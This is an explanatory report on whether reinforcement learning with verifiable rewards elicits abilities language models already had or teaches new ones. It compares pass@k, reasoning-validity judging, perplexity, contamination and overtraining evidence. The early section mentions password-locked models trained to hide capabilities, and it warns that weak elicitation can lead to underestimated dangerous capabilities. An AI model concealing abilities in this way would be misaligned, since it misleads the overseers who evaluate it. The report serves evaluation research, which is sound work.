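# When tests disagree about whether fine-tuning elicited old knowledge or taught new skills

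## Elicitation, new learning and the tests that separate them

Fine-tuning is further training of a language model after pretraining, the long first stage in which it learns to predict text. It often raises benchmark scores a great deal, but researchers disagree about why. The model may have learned something new, or it may only have become more reliable at something it could already do. Researchers use several tests to distinguish these possibilities, but the tests sometimes give opposite results on the same fine-tuned model.

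Training a reasoning model can appear to add ability or remove some, depending on how many attempts the test allows. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared a 32-billion-parameter model before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. The trained model did better with one attempt at each problem, but with 128 attempts the base model (the model before fine-tuning) solved about 9% more of the problems on a benchmark called Minerva.

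### Two explanations of a gain

Elicitation is training that makes a model use an ability or knowledge it already had, while new learning is training that gives a model an ability or knowledge it lacked. The distinction is hard to apply because it depends on what counts as already having an ability or knowledge.

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) informally defines capabilities in terms of prompts. A model exhibits a capability if it gives high-quality responses across inputs representative of the task. It possesses the capability if it exhibits it under some reasonable prompt, meaning one that does not supply what the task requires. For example, a reasonable prompt could ask the model to translate French words as a professional translator would, but could not include a French–English dictionary. Under this definition,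 it is hard to show that a model lacks a capability, because an untried prompt might reveal it. The definition also excludes abilities that no prompt reveals but a little fine-tuning would, which are the ones of interest in studying fine-tuning.

*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (Li and Liu, 2026) defines a model's accessible support as the set of behaviors it can practically produce within a finite budget of sampling, search and optimization. Training that makes behaviors inside this set more likely is elicitation, while training that changes the set is capability creation, which corresponds to new learning in this report. The definition needs a finite budget because a language model assigns some probability above zero to a vast number of token sequences (tokens are the word fragments it works with), so asking whether the base model could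 ever have produced an answer is too weak a test.

The boundary then depends on the sampling budget, as Li and Liu acknowledge. If a correct solution turns up once in 10,000 attempts, it is accessible to a laboratory that draws 100,000 samples but not to one that draws 100. Some tests disagree mainly because they use different budgets, not because of what training did to the model.

The distinction matters for forecasting. If a training method only elicits existing abilities, the best the base model can do with many attempts is a ceiling, and more training of the same kind should approach it and then stall. Yue and colleagues interpreted their results this way. They took the base model's score at 256 attempts as an approximate upper bound, and none of the six reinforcement learning algorithms they compared brought the trained model's single-attempt score within 40 points of it. If the method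 teaches new skills, a ceiling measured on the base model gives little guidance about where progress will end.

It also matters for judging what a model can do today. Developers test models for dangerous capabilities before release, and Greenblatt and colleagues warn that failing to elicit such a capability could lead to a catastrophic deployment decision. The AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* likewise treats good elicitation as protection against underestimating a model. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic AI evaluations, argues that a capability claim that omits the elicitation method describes only a testing configuration. In *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) add that a latent ability may need very little data or computing power to bring out, perhaps little enough for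 actors with few resources, whereas having to teach the ability would be a higher and more predictable barrier for them.

### Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

Much of the dispute concerns reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which trains a model on its own attempts at problems whose answers can be checked automatically. For each problem, the model samples a group of attempts, each consisting of a chain of thought (the written reasoning before the final answer) and an answer. A program compares each answer with the known solution or, for code, runs unit tests, then scores correct answers 1 and wrong ones 0. The training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make the successful attempts more probable and the failed ones less so.

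Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, write out the adjustment for a widely used algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). Each attempt *i* gets a weight, its advantage:

advantage = (reward of attempt *i* − group mean) / group standard deviation

If two of eight attempts are correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct attempt gets a weight of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all eight fail, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from that problem. The check doesn't cover the reasoning, so a lucky guess gets the same reward as a proof.

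Both features explain why many researchers suspect that RLVR mostly performs reweighting, that is, makes some of the answers a model could already produce more likely without adding new ones. Li and Liu give the argument a mathematical form. Many training objectives include a penalty, of strength β, for moving away from the base model. If *p*₀(*y*|*x*) is the base model's probability of response *y* to prompt *x*, and *R* is the reward, the best possible trained model under that objective is

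*q*(*y*|*x*) = *p*₀(*y*|*x*) · exp(*R*(*x*,*y*)/β) / *Z*(*x*)

where *Z* makes the probabilities sum to one. Say the base model answers correctly 1% of the time and β is 0.1. The formula multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e¹⁰, roughly 22,000, which takes them from 1 in 100 to better than 99 in 100. On a benchmark this would look like a new skill, though the trained model produces nothing that the base model did not. A response with a base probability of exactly zero stays at zero whatever its reward.

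Real training departs from this idealized formula. Yue and colleagues dropped the penalty altogether when they compared algorithms. The formula also treats each prompt separately, but a real network uses the same parameters for every prompt, so training on easier problems can change what the model produces on a hard one. The formula makes reweighting a natural first guess about an RLVR gain, but it cannot rule out new learning.

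### Pass@k

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of *k* sampled attempts at a problem is correct. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, all *k* fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*, so

pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

For *p* = 1%, pass@1 is 1% and pass@256 is about 92%. Coverage is the share of a benchmark's problems that a model solves at least once within a stated number of attempts.

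The formula shows how the ranking of two models can reverse as *k* grows. On a benchmark of two problems, a base model might solve each problem 1% of the time. After training, it might solve the first 90% of the time and never solve the second. Average pass@1 would rise from 1% to 45%, while average pass@256 would fall from 92% to 50%. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) calls this pattern pass@k inversion.

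With a large *k*, a model is more likely to solve a problem by guessing. Yue and colleagues note that with an astronomically large *k*, even tokens drawn uniformly at random would produce a correct solution, and that in mathematics a model can reach the right number through faulty reasoning. They consider code more reliable, since a program rarely passes a full set of unit tests by luck. A score of zero at *k* = 128 doesn't prove that a model can't solve a problem, because a model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts will fail 128 times in a row about 88% of the time.

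### Linear probes and learning curves

Pass@k is computed from a model's outputs, whereas a linear probe uses its internal activations, the numbers its layers compute while processing an input. The probe is a simple linear classifier that researchers train on these frozen activations to test what information can be read from them. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) presented probes as a way to measure how well the features at a given layer separate the classes, without affecting the model's training. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026), for example, probes could identify from activations alone which of five hidden concepts a fine-tuned model carried.

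A successful probe shows that the information is present in linear form, but not that the model relies on it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) states this limit for probing in general. In some conditions of the hidden-concept experiment, for example, the probes were almost perfect, yet the word for the concept did not rank high among the candidates when the researchers passed the activations through the model's own output layer.

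A learning curve plots performance against training steps or number of examples. Researchers usually take a quick rise as a sign of elicitation and a slow one as a sign of new learning. In *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026), a model learned the codes of medical terms. For terms it had latent knowledge of, it had stopped improving by the tenth pass through the data, but it kept learning the others through the twentieth.

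That reading is less secure than it looks. Donoway and colleagues point out that accuracy can improve with more data whether training elicits an ability or teaches it, and from the same starting score, because a hidden ability and a missing one look identical before training. An early jump may also come from the model learning the answer format. Greenblatt and colleagues deliberately hid abilities in models, so recovering them was elicitation by design. A single demonstration often restored most of the performance on tasks with long written answers, but multiple-choice questions took a few hundred. The pace of learning therefore depended heavily on the kind of task, even though the models already had the ability.

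### What each test assumes

In the remaining three tests, researchers check whether the reasoning behind a correct answer is valid, whether the trained model uses a strategy that the base model never showed, and whether a skill transfers to problems unlike those in training.

| Test | What it observes | Usual reading | Assumption behind that reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Whether any of *k* attempts passes the check | Problems the base model solves were already within its reach; newly solved ones suggest new learning | *k* is large enough to catch rare successes, and guesses seldom pass |
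| Validity of reasoning | Whether the chain of thought behind a correct answer is sound | Sound reasoning marks a real solution and excludes luck | The judge, human or model, reliably spots faulty reasoning |
| Novelty of strategy | Whether the trained model uses a method absent from the base model's attempts | A new method means new learning | The base model's attempts reveal all the methods it has, and pretraining did not include the task |
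| Transfer | Performance on problems that differ from the training problems | Success means the model acquired a general procedure | The test problems require that procedure, and the base model could not already solve them |
| Linear probe | Whether a linear classifier can read a property from the activations | The model already had the knowledge | Readable information is information the model can use |
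| Learning curve | How fast performance rises during training | Fast means elicitation, slow means new learning | Speed reflects prior ability more than task type, answer format or training settings |

### Three kinds of conflict

Sometimes two tests of the same model disagree. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked individual problems through RLVR and found that the model learned to solve some problems it could not solve at the start. Total coverage at 256 attempts still declined, because the model lost the ability to solve more problems than it gained. Both measurements can be correct, since total coverage gives only the net change. In weak-to-strong training, where a stronger model is fine-tuned on labels from a weaker one, the corresponding conflict is between probes and learning curves. Such cases require an explanation of how both results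 can be true.

In other cases researchers score the same test in two ways. Wen and colleagues still used repeated sampling but counted an attempt only if both its reasoning and its answer were correct, a measure they call CoT-pass@k. By this measure, the trained model they examined stayed ahead of the base model at every *k* they tried, up to 1,024, whereas the base model caught up when only the answer had to be correct. The disagreement is over what should count as a solution, and the outcome depends heavily on how accurately the reasoning is judged.

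Some results look comparable but come from very different experiments. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, report a family of programming puzzles on which the base model solved nothing in 128 attempts and the trained model reached a pass rate of 100%. They used a different model from the one tested on Minerva, with 4 billion parameters, puzzles in a programming syntax they invented, and an initial stage of training that gave partial credit for each test case passed, so the two results need not conflict. Their result refutes the claim that reinforcement learning can never take a model past its base, but leaves open what happened to the model tested on Minerva. Differences in training length can also make comparisons misleading. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) argues that early training may narrow the range of problems a model can solve and that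 prolonged training can widen it. If so, two teams could follow the same recipe, stop at different points and publish opposite findings.

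## One reasoning model scored by answers and by reasoning

Qwen2.5-32B-Base is a 32-billion-parameter model that Alibaba's Qwen team released in 2024. DAPO-Qwen-32B is the same model after RLVR with DAPO, an open-source recipe that builds on GRPO and trains on about 17,000 mathematics problems with integer answers. Yue and colleagues compared the two models by their final answers alone and found that the base model overtook the trained one once it had enough attempts. Wen and colleagues also required sound reasoning and found that the trained model stayed ahead on the hardest problems.

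### The comparison by answers

Most of the evidence in Yue and colleagues' paper comes from models other than DAPO-Qwen-32B. Their main mathematics comparison used Llama-3.1-8B and the 7-, 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5. A project called SimpleRL-Zoo had trained all of these with GRPO, rewarding only correct answers. The benchmarks ranged from GSM8K, which contains grade-school word problems, to AIME 2024, thirty problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination. The 9% gap on Minerva comes from SimpleRL-Zoo's 32-billion-parameter model. Yue and colleagues tested DAPO-Qwen-32B only on AIME 2024, alongside a 7-billion-parameter model called Oat-Zero. The trained models began nearly 30% ahead of their base models and fell behind as *k* grew.

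Base and trained models got the same prompt, with no worked examples, and could write up to 16,384 tokens. The researchers drew 128 samples per problem on most benchmarks and 1,024 on AIME 2024. They used a temperature of 0.6, which makes likely tokens even more likely, and a top-p of 0.95, which discards the least likely tokens at each step. The test therefore covers only what a base model produces under ordinary sampling, not everything it gives some probability to. Under these settings, the base models caught up with the trained models after tens or hundreds of attempts and then outperformed them.

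In a second experiment, the same team trained Qwen2.5-7B with six algorithms, and the pattern was less uniform. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, the base model solved 96.2% within 256 attempts, and all six trained models solved slightly more. On a harder test set drawn from the Omni-MATH benchmark, the base model solved 69.1% and the trained models between 67.0% and 69.7%. Coverage fell clearly only with longer training. After 450 steps of GRPO, it had dropped to 63.9% on the harder set, while single-attempt accuracy had risen from 10.2% to 28.3%.

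Yue and colleagues also listed which problems each model solved. On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems and its SimpleRL-Zoo version solved 19, all of which the base model also solved. In a sample of programming problems, the trained model solved 20, and the base model solved 19 of those. So at this number of attempts, RLVR added almost no problems to those the base model could already solve.

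The trained model's coverage may be lower because its attempts resemble one another, so extra samples add little. To test this, the researchers raised the trained model's temperature until its output was as varied as the base model's. Its coverage improved a little but stayed below the base model's, so the loss of variety explains only part of the gap.

### Perplexity as a test of whether the reasoning is new

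Two models can solve the same problem in different ways, so a shared list of solved problems doesn't show that the trained model reasons as the base model did. Yue and colleagues used perplexity to look at the reasoning itself. For a response of *T* tokens,

perplexity = exp( −(1/*T*) · Σ log *P*(token *t* | problem and earlier tokens) )

The researchers picked two AIME 2024 problems at random. For each, they collected 16 responses from the base model (Qwen2.5-7B), 16 from its SimpleRL-Zoo version, and 8 from OpenAI's o1. They then computed the base model's perplexity on each response. A low perplexity means that the base model would have predicted most of the tokens. The perplexities of the SimpleRL-Zoo responses fell in the lower part of the range for the base model's own responses, and the researchers concluded that the base model was already likely to generate such reasoning.

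This test covered only two problems, and again only the 7-billion-parameter pair. Perplexity also averages over every token, which can hide the step that matters. Suppose the base model gives 999 tokens of a solution a probability of 0.9 each, and gives the one token that starts the key idea a probability of one in a million. The perplexity is about 1.13, compared with 1.11 if all 1,000 tokens had a probability of 0.9. The base model would almost never produce that idea, but the perplexity barely changes. The result shows that the trained model writes the kind of text the base model writes, but ruling out a rare decisive step would require looking at the lowest token probabilities in each response rather than the average.

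### The comparison by reasoning

Wen and colleagues sampled DAPO-Qwen-32B and its base model up to 1,024 times per problem on five benchmarks: AIME 2024, AIME 2025, MATH-500, Minerva and AMC23, a set from another American contest. Scored on final answers, the base model again caught up. The researchers then had a second language model, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, judge the reasoning. Its prompt asked for calculation errors, logical errors, conceptual errors and omissions, followed by a yes or no on whether the reasoning was sound. If *d* of the *n* sampled attempts have both a correct answer and approved reasoning, then

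CoT-pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *d*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. This is the usual estimator for pass@k with *d* in place of the number of correct answers. The judge read each solution three times, and the researchers reported results for three rules, which required one approval, a majority or all three.

By this measure, the trained model led at every *k* on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, with a wider gap on 2025. The two models differed little on MATH-500 and AMC23, because the base model produced approved solutions within a few attempts. On Minerva, the trained model showed no improvement, which Wen and colleagues attribute to the benchmark's physics problems and free-form answers, both absent from DAPO's training data. The evidence for the reversal therefore comes only from the sixty competition problems in the two AIME sets.

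Some of the base model's correct answers come from very poor reasoning. One AIME 2024 problem concerns a rhombus whose corners lie on a hyperbola. The base model assumed that the rhombus was a square and misplaced the point where its diagonals cross, but still arrived at the correct answer, 480. On an AIME 2025 problem, it wrote a faulty Python program and stated that the output was 259, which was the correct answer.

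Wen and colleagues then ran the DAPO recipe to see when the reasoning improved. The share of correct answers with approved reasoning rose from the first steps, and CoT-pass@k on AIME 2024 improved within 20 steps of 16 parameter updates each. After 180 steps, accuracy was close to 100% on most of the easier training problems, but the judge still rejected the reasoning in a substantial fraction of the correct solutions. A model that already had the skill would be expected to improve this early, so the learning curve fits elicitation at least as well as new learning.

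### How much luck can explain

AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. A program that picked numbers at random would hit the right answer at least once about 12% of the time in 128 attempts and 64% of the time in 1,024. With 1,024 attempts, coverage based on answers is therefore weak evidence that a model can reason its way to a solution. Guessing also favors the base model, because its attempts vary more and so include more distinct answers.

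Yue and colleagues anticipated this objection and read solutions by hand. On GSM8K, they checked the problems that each model solved at least once but in fewer than 5% of attempts. The base model had 25 of these, and for 24 of them at least one correct answer came with valid reasoning. The trained model also had 25, with valid reasoning for 23. On AIME 2024, they first removed problems that Qwen2.5-7B could occasionally answer correctly without reasoning, which left 18. The curves for the 7-billion-parameter base and trained models still crossed. The base model solved seven of the hardest remaining problems. They set one aside as ambiguous and found valid reasoning for five of the other six, compared with four of six for the trained model.

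The GSM8K check makes it hard to argue that the base model merely guesses, at least on easy problems. The AIME check is weaker evidence, because five out of six is compatible with a true share anywhere from about 36% to nearly 100%, and the hand-checked models had 7 billion parameters, not 32 billion.

Yue and colleagues found the same crossing in programming, with a 7-billion-parameter model on three benchmarks and a 14-billion-parameter one on LiveCodeBench. Luck plays little part in these results because solutions must pass unit tests. However, Wen and colleagues cite the AceReason-Nemotron team, which reported that its trained model improved pass@k for *k* up to 1,024 and held a persistent lead on a later version of LiveCodeBench. That team concluded that its base model was probably guessing. The crossing in programming may therefore not extend to every training recipe.

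Another way to exclude luck is to require consistency. *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) proposes Cover@τ, which counts a problem as solved only if the model's success rate reaches a threshold τ, such as 20% or 80%. Blind guessing on AIME would not get near 20%. But the threshold also excludes problems for which the base model finds a sound solution once in 200 attempts, and the dispute is about such rare solutions. Cover@τ therefore measures a model's reliability better than it measures the limits of its ability.

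### How far the judge can be trusted

The case for CoT-pass@k depends on a judge model with 8 billion parameters. Wen and colleagues checked its verdicts by hand on some of the hardest problems and found it relatively robust. They also argue that repeating the verdicts reduces error, because a judge that wrongly approves a solution with probability *p* does so three times in a row with probability *p*³. The *p*³ figure is correct only if the errors are independent, which is doubtful when the same model reads the same text each time.

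*Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo, 2026) tested the judge by damaging solutions. The researchers took 720 solutions with correct answers, made four altered copies of each, and submitted all five versions to the original judge and two larger models. The table gives the percentage of solutions each judge approved by majority.

| Version of the solution | Final answer | Original judge | DeepSeek V4-Flash | Qwen3.6 |
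|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | Correct | 90 | 93 | 98 |
| One number changed midway | Correct | 92 | 93 | 98 |
| Last quarter of the reasoning deleted | Correct | 87 | 85 | 92 |
| Only the final answer changed | Wrong | 71 | 18 | 34 |
| Wrong answer substituted throughout | Wrong | 62 | 25 | 54 |

CoT-pass@k never needs a judge's verdict on a wrong answer, so the second and third rows matter most for the metric. Changing a number in the middle had no measurable effect on any judge, and deleting a quarter of the reasoning had only a small one. The last two rows help explain this, because the two larger judges rejected most solutions when only the final answer was wrong but accepted more of them when the same wrong number ran through the whole solution. They were mainly checking whether the reasoning and the answer agreed. The original judge accepted most of the wrong answers in both cases.

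Requiring three approvals didn't make the original judge more dependable. Under that rule, it passed only 36% of the unaltered solutions but 67% of those missing a quarter of their reasoning. This is partly because the judge often failed to give a verdict in the required form, which counts as a rejection under the rule.

The audit is less damaging to the DAPO comparison than these numbers suggest. Many readers would excuse a single altered digit as a slip, and Taşaltı and colleagues did not check by hand whether later steps used the altered number. The audit's solutions also came from newer Qwen3.5 models and were typically 12,000 to 24,000 tokens long on the competition problems. The flawed Qwen2.5-32B solutions that Wen and colleagues print are about a page long and contain errors as plain as treating a rhombus as a square, which a judge could catch even if it missed an altered digit.

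The judges did reject many solutions from the Qwen2.5 family. Taşaltı and colleagues found that at 64 attempts, requiring approved reasoning lowered the scores of Qwen2.5 models by about 20 points on average, compared with about 4 points for newer models. Four judges agreed on the Qwen2.5 drop to within two points, but their agreement is limited support for these results because they may share the same weakness.

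With many attempts, a lenient judge helps the base model. If the base model reaches the right answer 40 times through bad reasoning and the judge approves 5% of bad solutions, the chance that at least one is approved is 87%. Leniency should therefore have closed the gap on AIME, but the gap remained. A judge could create a false gap by rejecting sound solutions from the base model, perhaps because they are terse.

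One example from Wen and colleagues shows how this might happen. The base model was asked for the maximum of an expression. It tried a single point, got 1/4 and gave that as its answer, which was correct. The judge rejected the solution because it did not show that no other point gives a larger value. The solution is inadequate as a proof, but a contestant might well solve the problem that way. If RLVR taught the model to write out more of its justification, CoT-pass@k would rise even if the model had not become better at mathematics. Taşaltı and colleagues leave open whether the original judge responds more to the form of a solution than to its content.

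*Local Coherence or Global Validity?* (2025) describes a more structured check, in which GPT-4o translates each response into first-order logic and sorts any errors into defined types, but the translation still depends on a language model. If mathematicians graded both models' AIME solutions without knowing which model wrote them, their grades would provide stronger evidence than either approach.

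### Why rewarding answers can improve reasoning

DAPO's reward depends on the answer alone, so Wen and colleagues offer a theorem to explain why the reasoning should improve as well. For a given problem, let *p* be the probability that the model's reasoning is sound. Let α be the probability of a correct answer when the reasoning is sound, and β the probability when it is flawed. They assume that α is greater than β, and that each group of attempts is large enough to give a stable mean and a standard deviation σ above zero. The mean reward is then

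μ = *p*α + (1 − *p*)β

and the average GRPO advantage of an attempt is

sound reasoning: (α − μ)/σ = (1 − *p*)(α − β)/σ

flawed reasoning: (β − μ)/σ = −*p*(α − β)/σ

The average advantage is positive for sound attempts and negative for flawed ones, so on average an update makes sound reasoning more likely. Suppose that 10% of attempts use sound reasoning, and that sound attempts reach the correct answer 90% of the time and flawed ones 5% of the time. The average advantage is then about +2.24 for sound attempts and −0.25 for flawed ones. But a flawed attempt that reaches the correct answer still gets +2.53, the same as a sound attempt that reaches it.

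Wen and colleagues acknowledge that the main assumption can fail. Pretraining may leave a model with a bad habit that happens to give right answers on some type of problem, and RLVR would then reinforce the habit. The theorem also covers only the problems used in training, so whether the improvement carries over to new ones has to be tested.

The theorem assumes that the model already samples some sound reasoning. If *p* is zero, there is nothing to reinforce. An increase in *p* from 1% to 50% under RLVR is consistent with both the theorem and reweighting, so the theorem gives no reason to prefer new learning over elicitation as the explanation.

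The AIME results show more than the theorem does, because simple reweighting of this kind should let the base model catch up on CoT-pass@k too. A model that reasons soundly 1% of the time will almost certainly do so at least once in 1,024 attempts. A lasting gap means that the base model's chance was much lower on some problems, or that the judge was mistaken. That lower chance could still have been above zero. If the base model finds a sound solution once in 10,000 attempts on average, it has about a 90% chance of finding none in 1,024. RLVR could raise the rate to 10%, and the trained model would then almost certainly find one in 1,024 attempts. Under Li and Liu's definition, whether that counts as new learning depends on the sampling budget.

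Rewarding the rare solution directly is unlikely to produce a change of that size. DAPO samples 16 attempts each time it trains on a problem, so a solution with a one in 10,000 chance would appear about once in every 600 visits. The improvement would have to carry over from easier problems.

### Distillation as a contrast

In distillation, researchers train a model on text written by a stronger one. Yue and colleagues used a distilled model to show that pass@k can detect when training widens the range of problems a model can solve. They compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B with its RLVR version, Oat-Zero, and with a version that DeepSeek had trained on reasoning from its much larger R1 model. The distilled model solved more problems than the base model at every *k*. Testing a fine-tuned model with many samples therefore does not always produce the crossing seen after RLVR.

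Yue and colleagues conclude that distillation, unlike RLVR, introduces new reasoning patterns. But the two models they compare differ in more than training method, because the distilled model also learned from text containing R1's knowledge. Kim, Shrestha and colleagues, in *RLVR vs. Distillation*, partly separated these factors by distilling a teacher's responses to the kind of problems the student could already handle. Coverage did not always improve. They conjecture that it improves only when the teacher's text adds new knowledge, and that copying reasoning patterns alone raises accuracy but makes the student worse at the hardest problems, much as RLVR does.

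If they are right, whether the training data contains information the model lacked matters more than the choice between imitation and reinforcement. An RLVR reward carries little such information, since it only marks the model's own attempts as right or wrong. Wen and colleagues argue instead that a weak base model produces too few sound chains of thought for RLVR to work with, and that distillation succeeds by supplying them directly. Both accounts predict that distillation will help where RLVR stalls, so the success of the R1-trained model doesn't favor either one.

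### Benchmark problems in the pretraining data

A base model may also solve a problem because it saw the solution during pretraining, and with 1,024 attempts it needs to recall the answer only once. Checking the reasoning doesn't rule this out, because a memorized solution can be sound and would satisfy a human reader as easily as a model judge. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, lists such contamination among the confounders in the dispute over RLVR.

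Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, tested for memorization by giving models the first 60% of a problem's text and asking them to continue. Qwen2.5-7B reproduced the rest word for word for 21% of MATH-500 problems, 34% of AMC problems and 13% of AIME 2024 problems. It did so for only 0.4% of Minerva problems and for none from AIME 2025, which was released after the model. A version of Qwen2.5-7B specialized in mathematics completed 55% of MATH-500 problems and correctly answered 54% from the truncated text alone. Llama-3.1-8B completed 4% of MATH-500 problems and none of the AMC or AIME problems.

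Qwen2.5-32B probably memorized at least as much, though Wu and colleagues did not test it. In the related Qwen3 series, the 4-billion-parameter base model completed 22% of MATH-500 problems and the 14-billion-parameter one completed 44%. Qwen2.5-32B's coverage on MATH-500, AMC23 and AIME 2024 may therefore overstate what it can work out for itself. Wen and colleagues say they cannot tell whether it solves MATH-500 problems by reasoning or by recall.

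Contamination can inflate the gains from RLVR too. When Wu and colleagues trained the specialized 7-billion-parameter model with random rewards, its MATH-500 accuracy still rose noticeably, while Llama's barely changed or fell. They attribute the rise to GRPO's limit on how much each update can change a token's probability, typically 20% of its current value in either direction. For a token at 85%, the upper limit would be 102%, so the limit doesn't stop its probability from rising. As a result, random rewards tend to make memorized answers even more likely.

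Wu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B scored 68% on MATH-500 with a plain prompt and 40% with the official chat format, which its pretraining had not included. In Yue and colleagues' experiment with six algorithms, the same model rose from 34.5% to about 75% after RLVR. Much of that increase could come from the model getting used to the prompt rather than getting better at mathematics.

To rule out memorization, Wu and colleagues generated random arithmetic expressions with up to 20 steps. Because exact answers were rare, they rewarded numerical closeness to the correct answer. Only accurate rewards produced steady improvement, and the specialized model's score passed the best of 16 attempts by its base model. This is evidence that RLVR can raise a model above its base model's sampled performance on unseen problems. However, 16 attempts test the base model's limits less thoroughly than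 the 256 or 1,024 used elsewhere, and an answer can be closer without being correct.

Memorization doesn't account for all of the base models' badly reasoned correct answers either. Taşaltı and colleagues used problems from AIME 2026, held more than a year after Qwen2.5's release. The Qwen2.5 models still received credit for two to six fewer of the thirty problems when their reasoning also had to be approved. Guesswork or an overly strict judge must explain some of these cases.

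Wen and colleagues compared DAPO-Qwen-32B with its base model on five benchmarks, of which AIME 2025 and Minerva show the least sign of contamination. The trained model's lead in approved reasoning is largest on AIME 2025, where memorized solutions are unlikely to explain it. The trained model has no lead on Minerva. The AIME problems closely resemble the ones DAPO trained on, but many of the Minerva problems do not, which suggests that whatever RLVR added or brought out in this model did not extend far beyond competition mathematics.

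## Total coverage falls while unsolved problems become solvable

Yue and colleagues took the base model's higher coverage as evidence that RLVR adds no reasoning ability. But total coverage can fall even when some problems become newly solvable. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, published in June 2026, reported this pattern. Whether those gains are new learning depends on how many are real and whether the base model could already solve the same problems occasionally.

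### Counting gains and losses separately

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model specialized in mathematics, on the roughly 7,500 training problems of the MATH benchmark. The model attempted each problem eight times per epoch (pass through the data) for 20 epochs. In testing, it made 256 attempts per problem.

Averaged over Minerva and OlympiadBench (675 olympiad-level problems), pass@1 rose from about 26% to 37.3% by epoch 5, then barely changed, reaching 37.7% by epoch 20. Pass@256 fell from about 80% to 75.2% by epoch 5 and 70.6% by epoch 20. Over the last 15 epochs, the model's success rate on its training problems rose from 69% to 77%, while its accuracy on MATH-500 stayed near 72%.

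To explain the decline, the researchers tracked 976 problems from AIME 2025, Minerva and OlympiadBench. In 256 attempts at each problem, the base model solved 711 at least once and never solved the other 265. At epoch 20, the trained model solved 38 of the 265 but failed on 152 of the 711. The net loss of 114 problems, or 11.7% of the set, matches the decline in coverage.

### Why one success in eight saturates pass@256

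The researchers explain the losses through what they call overtraining, which is training on problems that can no longer improve the measure of interest. With eight attempts per problem, the lowest success rate above zero that the training process can observe is 1/8. If that were the true rate, then

pass@256 = 1 − (7/8)^256 ≈ 1 − 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁵

which leaves practically nothing to gain. More generally, a small increase in a problem's success rate *p* raises its pass@*k* at the rate

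*k*(1 − *p*)^(*k* − 1)

For *k* = 256, this rate is 256 when *p* is zero and about 4 × 10⁻¹³ when *p* is 1/8. Further training on a problem with one observed success can raise pass@1 by making the model more reliable, but pass@256 has almost no room to rise.

A single success in eight attempts can also be luck. If a model's true success rate on a problem is 0.2%, it has about a 1.6% chance of solving the problem at least once in eight attempts, and its pass@256 is only 40%. The argument therefore holds for most problems with an observed success, but not all. Problems without an observed success vary even more in their true success rates. At a true rate of 5%, all eight attempts fail 66% of the time, although the model would almost certainly solve the problem within 256 attempts.

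Saturation explains why more training stops improving pass@256, but not why it lowers it, since raising the success rate on a problem cannot lower that problem's pass@256. *The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025, a different team from the one that tested Qwen2.5 for memorization) proves that if training reweighted the answers to each question independently, according to an idealized formula, expected pass@*k* could not fall at any *k*. The losses must come from something the formula leaves out, most likely the parameters that all problems share. Training that favors one style of solution on problems where it works can also favor it on problems where it fails. Training on some problems could also improve results on others in the same way.

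### Training only on problems with no observed success

*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* tested the overtraining account by comparing four training runs. Each run updated the model only on problems it solved a particular number of times in eight attempts: zero, one, four or eight. The model still attempted every problem, so a problem could enter or leave the chosen group during training.

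Training only on problems with no successes raised pass@256 above the base model's level on the difficult benchmarks. Coverage tended to fall further as the number of successes in the chosen group increased. The overtraining account predicts this ordering, though each version had only one run.

In these runs, a model can learn from eight failures because every wrong attempt gets a reward of −1, which makes that attempt less likely. Under GRPO it would not learn from them, since equal rewards cancel out. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary*, from October 2025, derives that when an update lowers the score of a sampled token, it raises the scores of the other tokens in proportion to their current probabilities. The model therefore shifts toward its next most likely alternatives, some of which may lead to a correct answer.

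The researchers conclude that RLVR can expand what the model is able to solve. But elicitation can also raise pass@256 above the base model's level. If training raises the success rate on a problem from 0.3% to 3%, pass@256 rises from 54% to almost 100%, although the base model could already produce a correct answer. Penalizing frequent wrong answers also tends to make a model's attempts more varied, which can make it more likely that at least one of the 256 is correct. The experiment is good evidence that the choice of training problems affects coverage, but it doesn't establish whether the newly solved problems required anything the base model lacked.

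### How many of the new solutions are luck

The same uncertainty affects the 265 problems that the base model never solved. If the model solves a problem in 0.2% of attempts on average, it will fail all 256 attempts about 60% of the time. In a second set of 256 attempts, the unchanged model would solve that problem at least once about 40% of the time. Testing the base model twice would therefore have moved some problems from unsolved to solved.

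They handle this objection with a form of Fisher's exact test. Suppose the base model gets no correct answers in 256 attempts and the trained model gets *c*. If the true success rate had not changed, each correct answer could equally well have turned up in either set, so the probability that all *c* fall in the later one is

C(256, *c*) / C(512, *c*)

This is 50% for one correct answer, 25% for two, 3.1% for five and 0.7% for seven. A loss is the reverse, where the base model gives *c* correct answers and the trained model gives none.

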